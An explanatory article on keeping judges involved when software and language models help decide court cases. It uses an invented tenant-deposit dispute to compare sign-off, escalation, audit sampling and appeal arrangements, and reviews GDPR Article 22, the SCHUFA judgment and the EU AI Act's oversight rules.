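# Human oversight of automated court decisions and its effect on public acceptance

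## What does it mean for a human to be in the loop of a court decision?

Human oversight of automated court decisions means keeping a person involved when software does part of the work of deciding a case. Computers have long handled routine court paperwork. Courts and arbitration bodies have now begun to use language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text and produce their own, to summarise case files and draft rulings. Nearly all of these institutions say that a human still decides. This person is usually called the "human in the loop". Some writers apply the term to a judge who signs without reading as well as to one who reads every page, so the term alone gives little indication of how closely the judge reviewed the case.

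### A dispute over a deposit

An invented case illustrates the differences. A tenant moves out of a flat and asks for the 2,000-euro deposit back. The landlord keeps all of it, citing deep scratches in the living-room floor and a repair bill. The tenant replies that the floor was old and already scratched, and has photographs from the day they moved in. Suppose the law lets a landlord deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear.

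The tenant files a claim. If the landlord lives in another EU country, the tenant can use the European Small Claims Procedure. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Small claims* page, it covers cross-border claims of up to 5,000 euros and starts with a standard form, to which the claimant adds documents such as receipts and invoices. Software can handle most of this stage by checking that every box has an entry, copying out the names and the amount, and putting the claim in a queue. A clerk could step in when a claim does not fit the boxes, or move an urgent one forward.

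The court then has to establish what happened. Courts often decide small claims on paper, so the judge may never see the two parties in person. A machine could read the letters, sort the photographs by date and give the judge a one-page summary. This saves time, but it also gives the machine part of the decision. If the summary omits the one dated photograph in which the scratches already show, a judge who reads only the summary will decide the case without that evidence. The judge can prevent this by reading the file or calling a hearing.

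The next step is to apply the law, and the rule about ordinary wear does not specify how scratched a fifteen-year-old floor may be. Software could search for earlier rulings about old floors. It could also propose a result, such as 600 euros for the landlord and 1,400 back to the tenant. A judge might use the search and ignore the proposal, start from the proposal and adjust it, or adopt it unchanged. Someone must also write the reasons, and a language model can draft them for whichever result the judge picks.

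Then the judge signs. A signature after two hours with the file and a signature after thirty seconds look the same on the page.

Finally, the losing party may appeal, and a person could then decide the whole case afresh, even if no person had been involved before. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article, that a system "arguably" has a human in the loop if a person reviews the automated decision immediately and before anyone carries it out. If the landlord has already had to pay by the time a judge looks at the floor, the judge is correcting a decision that a machine made alone.

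### Adjudication, and who counts as being in the loop

The court adjudicates between the tenant and the landlord, which means that it decides a dispute (or, in a criminal court, a charge) by applying law to facts, and its decision binds the parties. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) defined adjudication as the form of decision that guarantees the people affected an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. The resulting decision must itself stand up to reason. An impartial judge is therefore not enough for adjudication, since people also expect impartiality from the judges at a livestock fair, who don't owe a cow's owner a chance to argue. Fuller also observes that a voter who dozes off during a campaign broadcast doesn't deserve the blame that falls on a judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments.

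On this account, the court owes the tenant attention as well as a result. Fuller derives the judge's role from the parties' participation, so his definition alone does not settle whether the judge must be human. It does imply that if a machine's summary omits the tenant's best photograph and nobody checks it, the tenant's participation has been damaged, even if the court reaches the right sum.

Full automation means that a machine decides the case and no person reviews the decision before it takes effect. Some courts have come near to this for simple money claims. In Estonia, a "semi-automated" procedure for claims of up to 8,000 euros automatically issues computer-generated orders based on the information the parties supply, according to the AI Justice Atlas' *Estonia* (2026), a country profile from Oxford. Germany has an automated procedure for orders to pay a debt. Šijanski and Barber,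 in an older account, explain that the code of civil procedure requires courts to deal with automated filings by the next business day. Such speed suits a debt that nobody disputes. If a landlord says the tenant ruined the floor and the tenant says the floor was old, the court has arguments to weigh, and the case looks much more like adjudication in Fuller's sense.

A court decision has a human in the loop when a machine does part of the deciding and a person can influence or change the outcome of the individual case. Such arrangements lie between full automation and a judge working unaided. This definition excludes programmers, because if everyone who worked on the software counted, every court would have a human in the loop and the term would be useless for comparing courts. Crootof and colleagues fairly warn, however, that lawmakers who look only at the person beside the final decision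 overlook the people who design every such system, choose its data and carry out its results.

Scholars disagree about how much the person must be able to do. Crootof and colleagues include anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, even if that person is ineffective. They chose this broad definition because laws regularly place people in automated processes without making sure they can do the job. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) require the person to have "some degree of meaningful influence" over particular cases. Modest influence can be enough, such as moving a case up the queue or deciding which cases deserve more of the institution's resources. The person's influence can also extend to overriding the machine.

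A judge may sign the deposit ruling unread because the court allows no time to read it and no way to change it. Crootof and colleagues would count that judge as in the loop, but Brennan-Marquez and colleagues would not. The second, stricter definition is better for working out what a human contributes to a ruling, since someone without influence contributes nothing. The looser one is also useful because it matches what courts and legislators often mean when they promise that a human is involved.

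Even under the stricter definition, whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a modern lift, which has no operator. No human is in the loop if the task is moving the cabin up and down, but every passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, in the deposit dispute, a judge who thinks hard about a machine's summary is in the loop for applying the law but not for establishing the condition of the floor.

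### Being in the loop and appearing to be in it

The tenant sees almost none of this and just receives a letter with a name at the bottom. We therefore need to distinguish actual human involvement, which is the person's influence on the outcome, from visible human presence, which is the involvement that the parties or the public can see or hear about, whatever its influence. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues combine the two in a grid of four cells. The labels below are theirs, and the examples adapt them to the deposit dispute.

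| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | *Manifest humanity*: a judge reads the file, hears both parties and decides | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: an official signs the machine's ruling and has no power to change it |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | *Faux automation*: a portal advertises automatic rulings, but a clerk behind it picks the result | *Full automation*: software issues the order, and both parties know it |

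Brennan-Marquez and colleagues place most traditional adjudication in the manifest humanity cell. This cell also includes decisions made with the help of machines, such as when a judge uses software to find earlier rulings about floors and then makes up his or her own mind in open court.

The word "skeuomorphic" comes from design. A skeuomorph is an ornament that used to have a function, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. The term can describe a machine that passes for a person, but also a real person whose role the system has made ornamental. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at an American vehicle-registration office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is on a phone instead of on paper. The driver pleads because the clerk is a person and may be sympathetic, but the clerk has no authority to depart from the rules. In a court, the counterpart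 would be an officer who listens to the tenant over a video link and then reads out a result that the officer cannot change. The tenant would waste effort trying to persuade the officer, and might not learn that nobody at the hearing could change the result.

Faux automation has the opposite effect, leading people to blame an algorithm for a person's mistake. Suppose that the portal's hidden clerk mixes up two sets of photographs. The tenant, believing that an algorithm made the mistake, demands that the court get rid of it, when real automation might have avoided the error. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' examples include no courts and come from commerce, such as an expenses app whose "smart" scanning relied on people hired to type in the receipts. But people can believe in a machine judge even when nothing was designed to deceive them. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia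 was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and denied that there had ever been such a project, or even the ambition.

In the last cell, the parties know that software alone decides. The grid's label is narrower than the ordinary meaning of full automation, which also covers software that decides behind a powerless official. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think that people may accept open automation where the stakes are low and the task is rote, and also in lotteries over weighty things, which are meant to keep anyone from judging who deserves what. An undisputed claim for a deposit could perhaps qualify as rote, but the quarrel about the floor probably could not.

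The grid is a simplification, as its inventors admit in a footnote. A person can have more or less influence, and onlookers can know that a person is involved but misjudge what that person does. The second complication is probably the important one for courts. A tenant who reads a judge's name under the ruling knows that a judge took part, but may wrongly assume that the judge looked at the photographs.

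### Correctness, acceptance and authority

Courts were concerned with appearances long before they used software. American judges must step aside from a case if they are partial or merely seem to be. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite this rule as an example of the law protecting an appearance even where it makes no difference to the result, because people would otherwise lose faith in the court.

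Faith in the court is close to what researchers call acceptance, which is the willingness to use a decision procedure, regard its result as binding and comply with it. Studies measure acceptance in different ways, and someone who would comply with a ruling may still have preferred a different procedure. Acceptance differs from correctness, which means getting the facts and the law right. The court may divide the 2,000 euros as the law requires and still leave the tenant convinced that nobody looked at the evidence. Or both parties may accept the ruling and pay even though the summary missed the crucial photograph.

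Legitimacy, in the sense of rightful authority, is separate from both correctness and acceptance. If a retired lawyer with no appointment posed as the judge, heard both sides patiently and reached the right sum, the tenant and landlord might both accept the ruling, but he would have had no right to bind them. Psychologists often use "legitimacy" for what people believe about an authority. Tom Tyler, in a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote, describes legitimation as placing something within a framework through which people see it as right and proper, which encourages them to accept it. That belief is a cause of acceptance, but it can be mistaken, so no survey of litigants could show that a machine, or a judge who defers to one, has the right to decide.

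Procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its outcome, also affects acceptance. The tenant can think the hearing fair or unfair whether they win or lose. That opinion can be shaped both by how the case is actually conducted and by how it appears to be conducted, so a human presence might affect acceptance even where it doesn't change the ruling.

### Two questions about the human

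A court may put a person in the loop for several reasons at once. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind for the human, including correcting the machine's errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of those affected, providing someone to hold responsible, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. They complain that lawmakers seldom specify which roles they want, so nobody can tell whether the human has succeeded.

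Much of the argument about having a human in the loop of court decisions is over whether the human improves the decision and whether the human makes it easier to accept.

An example from public administration suggests that human review can reduce errors, but not by enough. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Without human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check and, if no answer came, began to seize their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of these fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure precisely what the reviewers added, and an error rate of 44 percent would be unacceptable in any court. Banks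 (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too large a task for judges alone.

The second question, whether a judge makes rulings on deposits easier to accept, needs different evidence from the first, whether the judge improves them. Researchers can test for improvement by comparing rulings made with and without the judge's review against the facts and the law. To test acceptance, they have to ask tenants and landlords, or watch what they do, and these people can respond only to involvement they see or hear about. If a clerk restores the missing photograph to the summary without the tenant knowing, the ruling improves but the tenant has no more reason to trust it. A judge who signs rulings without reading them may reassure the tenant without improving the rulings. Whether a court may properly seek acceptance in that way is a moral question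 that neither kind of evidence can answer.

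## How little can the human do, and what does each arrangement achieve?

A court that lets software decide deposit claims can keep a judge involved with far less work than having a judge decide them all. A judge can approve each draft ruling before the court issues it (sign-off). The software can decide routine claims and pass the rest to a judge (escalation). Judges can re-decide a random sample of the rulings (audit sampling). Or a judge can review a claim only when a dissatisfied party asks for one (appeal to a human).

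The labels in the legal literature don't reliably distinguish these arrangements. *Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025), a master's thesis on courts in the EU and the UK, places the judge "on the loop" when software drafts the whole decision and the judge approves or rejects it. Melanie Fink, a legal scholar whom Deputat cites, uses "in the loop" when a person must guide or validate every output before it takes effect, so the two labels cover much the same judge. It is safer to describe each arrangement by who acts, when, with what information and with what power.

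An imaginary court receives 10,000 deposit claims a year, and its software, left alone, decides 800 of them wrongly. All the numbers in this example are made up. The example also assumes, for now, that judges never turn a correct ruling into a wrong one. If nobody checks the rulings, judges spend no time and all 800 errors stand. If judges re-decide every claim, spend an hour on each and correct 90 percent of the errors, they need 10,000 hours and leave 80 errors. The four arrangements fall between these extremes.

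### Sign-off

The software reads the file and drafts a complete ruling, with the facts, the sum and the reasons. The ruling doesn't bind the tenant or the landlord until a judge approves it. Formally, the judge can approve the draft, rewrite it or reject it. The judge can also open the whole file, if there is time.

The main drawback is the time it takes, because the judge reviews every claim. At six minutes a file, 10,000 claims take 1,000 hours. If the judge spots 30 percent of the errors, the court corrects 240 of the 800 wrong rulings and issues the other 560.

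In six minutes, a reviewer can read a short ruling and notice that the deductions don't add up, or that the reasons favour the tenant while the order favours the landlord. The reviewer would hardly have time to go through the photographs and notice that the draft has left one out.

A better draft could help the human do more in the six minutes. In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) argues that an explanation helps an adjudicator only if it uses legally meaningful concepts or facts of the case. Many programs that predict rulings rely instead on statistical features of the text, such as how often certain word sequences occur, which have no bearing on who should win. If a separate method generates the explanation afterwards, it can mislead the reader about the real basis of the prediction. Branting therefore proposes a two-stage system in which one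 model identifies factual features in the documents and another derives the result from them. A system for internet domain name disputes had separate models for 46 such features, including whether the domain name contained the complainant's entire trademark.

In the deposit case, the equivalent would be a line like "no photograph shows scratches on the day the tenant moved in". A judge could check that against the file in a minute or two. Branting argues for the design but doesn't test it on judges, so we don't know how far it would raise the 30 percent.

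In his lecture *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicts that a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions will end up approving them because time and money will be short. He adds that software will be able to give judges "assistance" much faster than they can check it. This is an experienced judge's forecast, not a measurement, but the potential time savings support his concern. Cutting each review from six minutes to two would save the invented court 667 hours a year, and every ruling would still be signed.

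### Escalation

The important human work in this arrangement begins before any claim arrives, when someone writes the criteria for sending a case to a judge. These might cover claims that exceed a certain sum, involve an allegation of fraud, or include conflicting photographs from the two sides. The software applies the criteria to each file. If a claim meets none of them, the software decides it and the court issues the order without a judge. If a claim meets any of them, a judge takes over with the full file and all the usual judicial powers.

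Suppose the criteria select 1,500 claims, and these contain 400 of the 800 errors the software would make. Judges spend an hour on each claim, or 1,500 hours in total, and correct 360 of the 400 errors, or 90 percent. The 8,500 claims that no judge reviews contain the other 400 errors. With the 40 that judges miss, 440 errors remain.

The judges review these cases carefully, but they cannot correct an error in a claim that looked routine. In the example of the missing photograph, if the software fails to register the photograph, it finds no conflict between the two sides' evidence. The claim then does not meet the criterion for conflicting evidence, so the error that makes the ruling wrong also keeps it from reaching a judge.

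The value of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on the criteria for escalating claims. In the example, about 27 percent of the escalated claims would have been decided wrongly without a judge, compared with 8 percent of all claims. If the 1,500 claims were chosen at random instead, only 120 of them would contain errors. The judges would correct 108 of these, and 692 errors would remain among all the claims, even though the judges worked just as long and as carefully.

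German tax offices use a version of escalation. German law lets them fully automate tax assessments, according to the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that a risk management system searches the returns for suspicious cases, which an official must check by hand. The law also requires the offices to review a random selection of returns and allows officials to pick out further cases themselves, so officials can also check returns that the system rates as harmless.

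The tax offices keep the technical details of the system secret because a tax evader who knew them could write a return to get around it. A court would find such secrecy harder to defend, since the tenant who loses 2,000 euros has good reason to ask why a judge looked at the neighbour's case and not theirs.

Escalation can also leave people with a lot of work, even if most cases never reach them. Vos mentions in his 2026 lecture that eBay reportedly resolves 90 percent of some 60 million disputes a year without human intervention. The remaining tenth would be about six million disputes a year.

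### Audit sampling

Under an audit, the software decides all 10,000 claims and the orders take effect. A clerk then draws 5 percent of the files at random, and a judge decides those 500 claims again. The judge should work from the original documents and see the software's result only after deciding, because knowing it earlier could influence the second decision. If the two results differ and the software was wrong, the court corrects the ruling.

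At an hour a file, reviewing the sample takes 500 hours. The sample will contain about 40 errors, of which the judge catches 36, leaving 764 across all the claims. This is a poor use of a judge's time for correcting individual rulings, because each correction takes almost 14 hours, compared with a little over four under either sign-off or escalation. The 9,500 claims outside the sample are decided entirely by automation.

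By spending 500 hours on review, the court gets an estimate of how often the software goes wrong. The judge finds errors in 36 of 500 files, or 7.2 percent. If the court knows that its judges miss a tenth of errors, it can adjust the figure to 8 percent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5.5 and 10.5 percent. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish this software from a program that gets a quarter of its cases wrong, but not to detect a rise from 8 percent to 9. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many files.

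The other arrangements give misleading estimates of the software's error rate, which is 8 percent. A court that counted only the corrections made at sign-off would find 240 in 10,000 rulings and might conclude that the rate is 2.4 percent, because judges under sign-off miss most errors. Judges who saw only escalated claims would find errors in 24 percent of them, because those claims are unusually troublesome.

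An audit can miss rare faults. If a fault causes errors in ten claims a year, there is about a 60 percent chance that the sample will include none of them. An audit also will not reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the software. For example, if the tenant's photograph never reached the court's file, both will decide without it.

The findings can still do more good than the 36 corrections. If most of the errors in the sample concern old floors, for example, the court can have the software repaired and reopen this year's other rulings about old floors. A repair that removes a quarter of the errors would prevent 200 next year. If the court does neither, it will know that roughly 760 rulings are wrong but not which ones.

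### Appeal to a human

In this arrangement the parties decide which cases a judge sees. The software rules on every claim, and the court sends out the ruling with its reasons and a deadline for objecting. If the tenant or the landlord objects in time, a judge decides the case from scratch and can replace the ruling. It matters whether the court suspends the order in the meantime, because a tenant who wins on appeal after a year has gone without the deposit for that year.

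Only the judge on appeal receives a complaint from someone who was there. A tenant, for example, can write that the ruling does not mention the photograph taken on moving day. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Steven Shavell (1995) justified appeals on the grounds that litigants often know when a tribunal has made a mistake, and an appeals process uses that knowledge. It also costs less than reviewing every case, because the higher tribunal hears only some of them. Shavell was writing about tribunals in general, but his reasoning applies equally well when software makes the first decision, as long as the parties can tell from the ruling what went wrong.

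Suppose that the parties appeal 20 percent of the wrongly decided claims and 3 percent of the rest, which makes 160 justified appeals and 276 unjustified ones. The judges spend an hour on each of the 436 cases and correct 90 percent of the errors in them. That is 144 corrections, and 656 errors remain across all the claims. More than a third of the appealed rulings are wrong, a higher share than among the escalated claims, so the parties in this example are better at finding errors than the court's criteria. Each correction takes only about three hours of the judges' time.

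Most of the errors never reach a judge, however, because nobody appeals in 640 of the 800 wrongly decided claims. Some tenants will not realise that the ruling is wrong. Others will miss the deadline or decide that 150 euros isn't worth another form. Appeals are especially bad at catching a fault that costs many people a little each. If the software regularly deducts 40 euros too much for cleaning, each tenant has little reason to object, although the total may be large. Shavell (2010) notes a related problem, which is that a reversal that makes new law may serve the public without helping the person who has to bring the appeal.

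### Which parties ever see a judge?

The table collects the results for the invented court.

| Arrangement | Judges' hours | Errors left | Claims a judge handles | What the parties see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 800 | 0 | No judge |
| Sign-off | 1,000 | 560 | 10,000 | A judge's name on every ruling |
| Escalation | 1,500 | 440 | 1,500 | A judge in the escalated claims only |
| Audit sampling | 500 | 764 | 500 | Nothing, unless the court corrects the ruling |
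| Appeal to a human | 436 | 656 | 436 | A judge in the appealed claims, and an offer of one in the others |

Each claim has two parties, so 20,000 people or firms receive a ruling. Under sign-off, all of them receive a ruling with a judge's name on it, but none has met the judge. Under escalation, a judge works through the cases of 3,000 parties. Under appeals, 872 parties come before a judge. Perhaps only the 72 parties whose rulings the court corrects would notice an audit.

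With sign-off, more than six times as many parties see a human involved as with escalation, but 120 more errors remain. A court would choose sign-off if it cared only about being seen to have judges, and escalation if it cared only about the number of wrong rulings and had another 500 hours available.

The court can also change what people see without changing any result. If it printed a sentence on every ruling explaining that judges regularly re-decide a random sample, all 20,000 parties would know about the audit, but 764 rulings would still be wrong. Conversely, if the judges under sign-off stopped opening the drafts and approved them in batches, errors would rise from 560 to 800 while the parties saw the same names as before.

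Sometimes the parties don't know whether software helped the judge with their case. Two California courts are testing a tool that can draft orders, and according to the headline of CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), people won't know if it is looking at their case. Legal Cheek's *‘Robo judges’ could make legal rulings, says Master of the Rolls* (2023) reports that Vos wanted parties to know which decisions judges make and which machines make, and always to be able to appeal to a human judge. Courts can easily tell parties who made the decision under escalation, but this is harder to answer honestly under sign-off, because the software wrote the ruling and the judge spent six minutes on it.

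### How a single assumption changes the ranking

The order in the table depends on the invented figures, above all on the assumption that judges catch 30 percent of errors at sign-off. If the other figures stay the same, sign-off leaves fewer errors than escalation when judges catch more than 45 percent, and more errors than appeals when they catch fewer than 18 percent. At 50 percent, for example, sign-off leaves 400 errors and takes 500 fewer hours than escalation. At 10 percent, it leaves 720 errors and takes more than twice as long as appeals.

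A ruling carries the judge's name in all of these situations, so a court has to test its reviewers to find out which one it is in. It could, for instance, have other judges re-decide a random sample of the approved rulings.

The example also generously assumes that judges never change a correct ruling to a wrong one. This risk is greatest under sign-off, because the judge reviews all 9,200 correct drafts. If judges wrongly changed 1 percent of the correct rulings they reviewed, sign-off would add 92 errors, for a total of 652. Appeals would add about three, for a total of 659, so sign-off's large advantage over appeals would almost disappear.

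A court can combine arrangements. If the invented court escalates 1,500 claims and also allows appeals in the 8,500 that the software decides alone, with the same appeal rates as before, it gets 323 appeals, which correct another 72 errors. In total, the court uses 1,823 hours and leaves 368 errors, and every party either has a judge or can ask for one. This count gives every error the same weight, but a court might reasonably prefer to leave ten mistakes of 20 euros than one of 2,000.

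### Letting the parties choose the machine

In the arrangements above, the court sends claims to the software whether or not the parties agree. It could instead ask them first and let the software decide only if both consent. Otherwise, a judge would decide the claim as usual.

The legal commentator David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, proposes such a step for minor cases, with a right of appeal to a human judge. His example is a traffic ticket he received in January and was still waiting to contest in court. He writes that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" if the court had offered one. He grants that the ruling might have been unfair, but says the same of rulings by human judges. Vos made a similar suggestion about larger sums in an earlier speech, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *Keynote speech by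 the Master of the Rolls*. He said that people claiming compensation for injuries might prefer a machine's assessment to waiting two years for a similar figure from a judge, especially if they could still appeal to a judge.

Consent means that the people who bear the risk of an error have agreed to run it, and they can still appeal if they regret the choice, but it does not make the software more accurate. The two sides may also differ in how soon they want a decision. The tenant wants the deposit back soon, while the landlord already has the money and may be happy to wait. Refusals also take up judges' time. If either side refuses in 4,000 of the 10,000 claims, and a judge spends an hour on each, the court needs 4,000 hours for those claims alone, far more than any of the four arrangements would take for all 10,000.

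Karin Schwartz (2026), a California judge, sets out a more detailed version in *The agentic referee* for disputes over discovery, the stage before trial at which each side must hand over documents and information. A single motion can contain dozens or hundreds of separate disputes, and in the department where Schwartz sat until recently, the first free hearing date was more than four months away. Under her proposal, both sides agree to submit the motion to a vetted AI system. The system receives the same papers as a judge would and may not look for facts elsewhere. It proposes a ruling on each dispute, with reasons, and sends both sides the same text. Either side can object to any part of it. The judge then decides the contested parts independently, and there may be only a handful of them.

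This arrangement resembles an appeal, except that the parties object while the ruling is still a proposal. It also resembles escalation, except that the parties, rather than the court's criteria, determine what goes to the judge. Schwartz argues against adding sign-off, because a judge who had to verify the entire proposal before the parties saw it would in effect have to decide the motion first, and much of the benefit would disappear. She acknowledges that omitting this check may conflict with a California rule on checking AI output.

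Schwartz's safeguard works only if the parties can find mistakes, so she limits the proposal to opponents who have lawyers and are of roughly equal strength. She would also keep the most severe sanctions for human judges. Those limits would exclude many deposit disputes. A tenant without a lawyer, facing a company that owns 500 flats, may not recognise a legal error in a well-written proposal, and the judge would then never hear of it. Neither Lat nor Schwartz reports a trial of the idea, so their articles don't show how many parties would agree or how many errors they would find.

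It is also uncertain how long parties would have a real choice. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, expects courts to use machine decisions only with the parties' agreement at first, but thinks that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" once people see how much quicker and cheaper these decisions are. In the same speech, he insists that people should give up a human decision only after fully informed consent and a change in the law. These statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who agrees out of habit to get a ruling in minutes may not have thought about giving up a human judge.

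People can also agree without much of a choice. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, argues that machine adjudication is more likely to flourish in American forced arbitration than in the courts. In forced arbitration, a company's standard contract sends any future dispute to a private arbitrator, and a customer who wants the product has to accept the clause. A lease could similarly send disputes to software. The tenant would have consented by signing, years before any dispute and probably without reading the clause.

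The right of appeal is the part of Lat's proposal that would protect such a tenant, but its future is also uncertain. In his August 2026 lecture, Vos asks whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case, and does not answer. In the invented court, appeals correct 144 rulings a year. If every tenant signed a lease that sent disputes to software and excluded appeals, no judge would see any of the 10,000 claims, and all 800 errors would stand.

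## What does the law require the human to do?

A European court that wanted software to decide deposit claims would first have to consider Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A ruling that lets the landlord keep 600 euros of the tenant's money has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies depends mainly on how much a judge must do before the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

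### When a signature is not enough

Under Article 22's three exceptions, software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A court has no contract with the tenant. Consent is a weak basis because, according to the GDPR's preamble, consent to a public authority is unlikely to be freely given. In practice the court would need legislation, like the German law that lets tax offices automate assessments.

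A court could try to avoid the article by having a judge sign each ruling. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's advice to the public, describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention". On a literal reading, any signature might therefore be enough.

The EU's data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators call anything less a "token gesture". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British guide to human review by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, uses the same phrase and adds that the review should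 be timely.

A judge has the authority and competence to change an automated decision, so in court the doubt is whether the judge has considered all the relevant data. If the machine's summary omits a dated photograph that matters to the claim, a judge who reads only the summary has not done so. The guidelines set no minimum time for review. Six minutes with the whole file might be enough for a claim with two documents but too little for one with forty.

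Only natural persons have rights under Article 22, so a company that owns 500 flats could not invoke it. The tenant's protection is also uncertain, because the GDPR's preamble describes the decisions covered as "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and a ruling on the state of a floor may not evaluate the tenant. The article itself contains no such limit, so the tenant would probably win that argument. Enforcement is harder against a court, because data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the tenant would probably have to raise the point on appeal.

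### When the machine's output is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to rely on a human at the end of the process. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

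The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan. The CJEU held that where a score plays "a determining role" in this way, establishing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Since software calculates the score, the decision is solely automated, whatever the bank's employees do afterwards. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency could present its score as mere preparation and owe the customer no explanation, and the bank generally could not give her one because it would not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

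If judges follow draft rulings in almost all cases, much as the banks in the SCHUFA case relied on credit scores, a tenant could argue that the software decided the claim when it wrote the draft. The argument is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect. SCHUFA involved three parties, and the CJEU relied on the gap in protection between the agency and the bank. A court that runs its own software leaves no such gap, because it can open its files and explain the result. The comparison is much closer if a private company supplies the software and keeps its workings secret. The facts could also differ. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU took the banks' strong reliance on scores from the German court's description, and another national court might find that judges rely less on drafts.

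Reliance on the software would also be difficult to prove from approval rates. In the invented court from the previous section, judges under sign-off correct 240 of 10,000 drafts and approve the other 97.6 percent. But the software gets 92 percent of claims right, so even a perfect judge would approve 92 percent. A high approval rate may mean that judges defer to the software or that the software is good. Distinguishing the two would require checking what judges do with the wrong drafts.

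In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text that emerged among the member states' governments appears to drop this change.

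Legislators had meanwhile split the package, handling the amendments to the EU's AI Act separately because deadlines in August 2026 were close, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Those amendments became law in July 2026 and did not change the GDPR. A revived proposal would matter less to courts than to companies, because only companies have contracts with the people they decide about.

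### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) addresses human oversight through product regulation, by imposing duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to concrete facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution also count. The Act's preamble limits these to proceedings with legal effects for the parties, and excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments (European Union, 2024). In the deposit case, software that proposes 600 euros for the landlord would be high-risk, but software that puts the claim in a queue probably would not.

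The summary is harder to classify. The Act exempts a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. A vendor could call a one-page summary preparatory, but a summary that leaves out the photograph that decides the case would greatly influence the outcome. The vendor makes this assessment first, so some summarising tools may be used in courts without the high-risk safeguards until an authority or a court disagrees.

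Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any case, and to stop the system. The design should help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when the evidence contradicts it. Recital 73 makes the provider responsible for identifying suitable oversight measures before the system goes on the market. The court, as the user, must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

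These requirements mostly concern what the judge *can* do. Article 14 does not oblige a judge to check every draft. For remote biometric identification, the same article generally requires two people to verify each match before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for courts. A drafting tool with clear warnings and a working "reject" button could therefore comply with Article 14 even if the judge never pressed the button.

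The paper *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that these duties need to be spelled out further, and it treats overseers as parts of a compound decision process rather than as individuals acting alone. This is a sensible way to read the court's duty to support its overseers, because a court that gives its judges six minutes a file is partly responsible for the resulting errors.

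The preamble to the EU AI Act is stronger than its articles. Under the preamble, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Preambles guide the interpretation of EU laws but don't create binding rules, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include a fully automated court. The sentence is therefore a strong argument against such a court, though weaker than an article would be. "Human-driven" is also vague, and could include a judge who approves a system's decision as well as one who decides the case personally.

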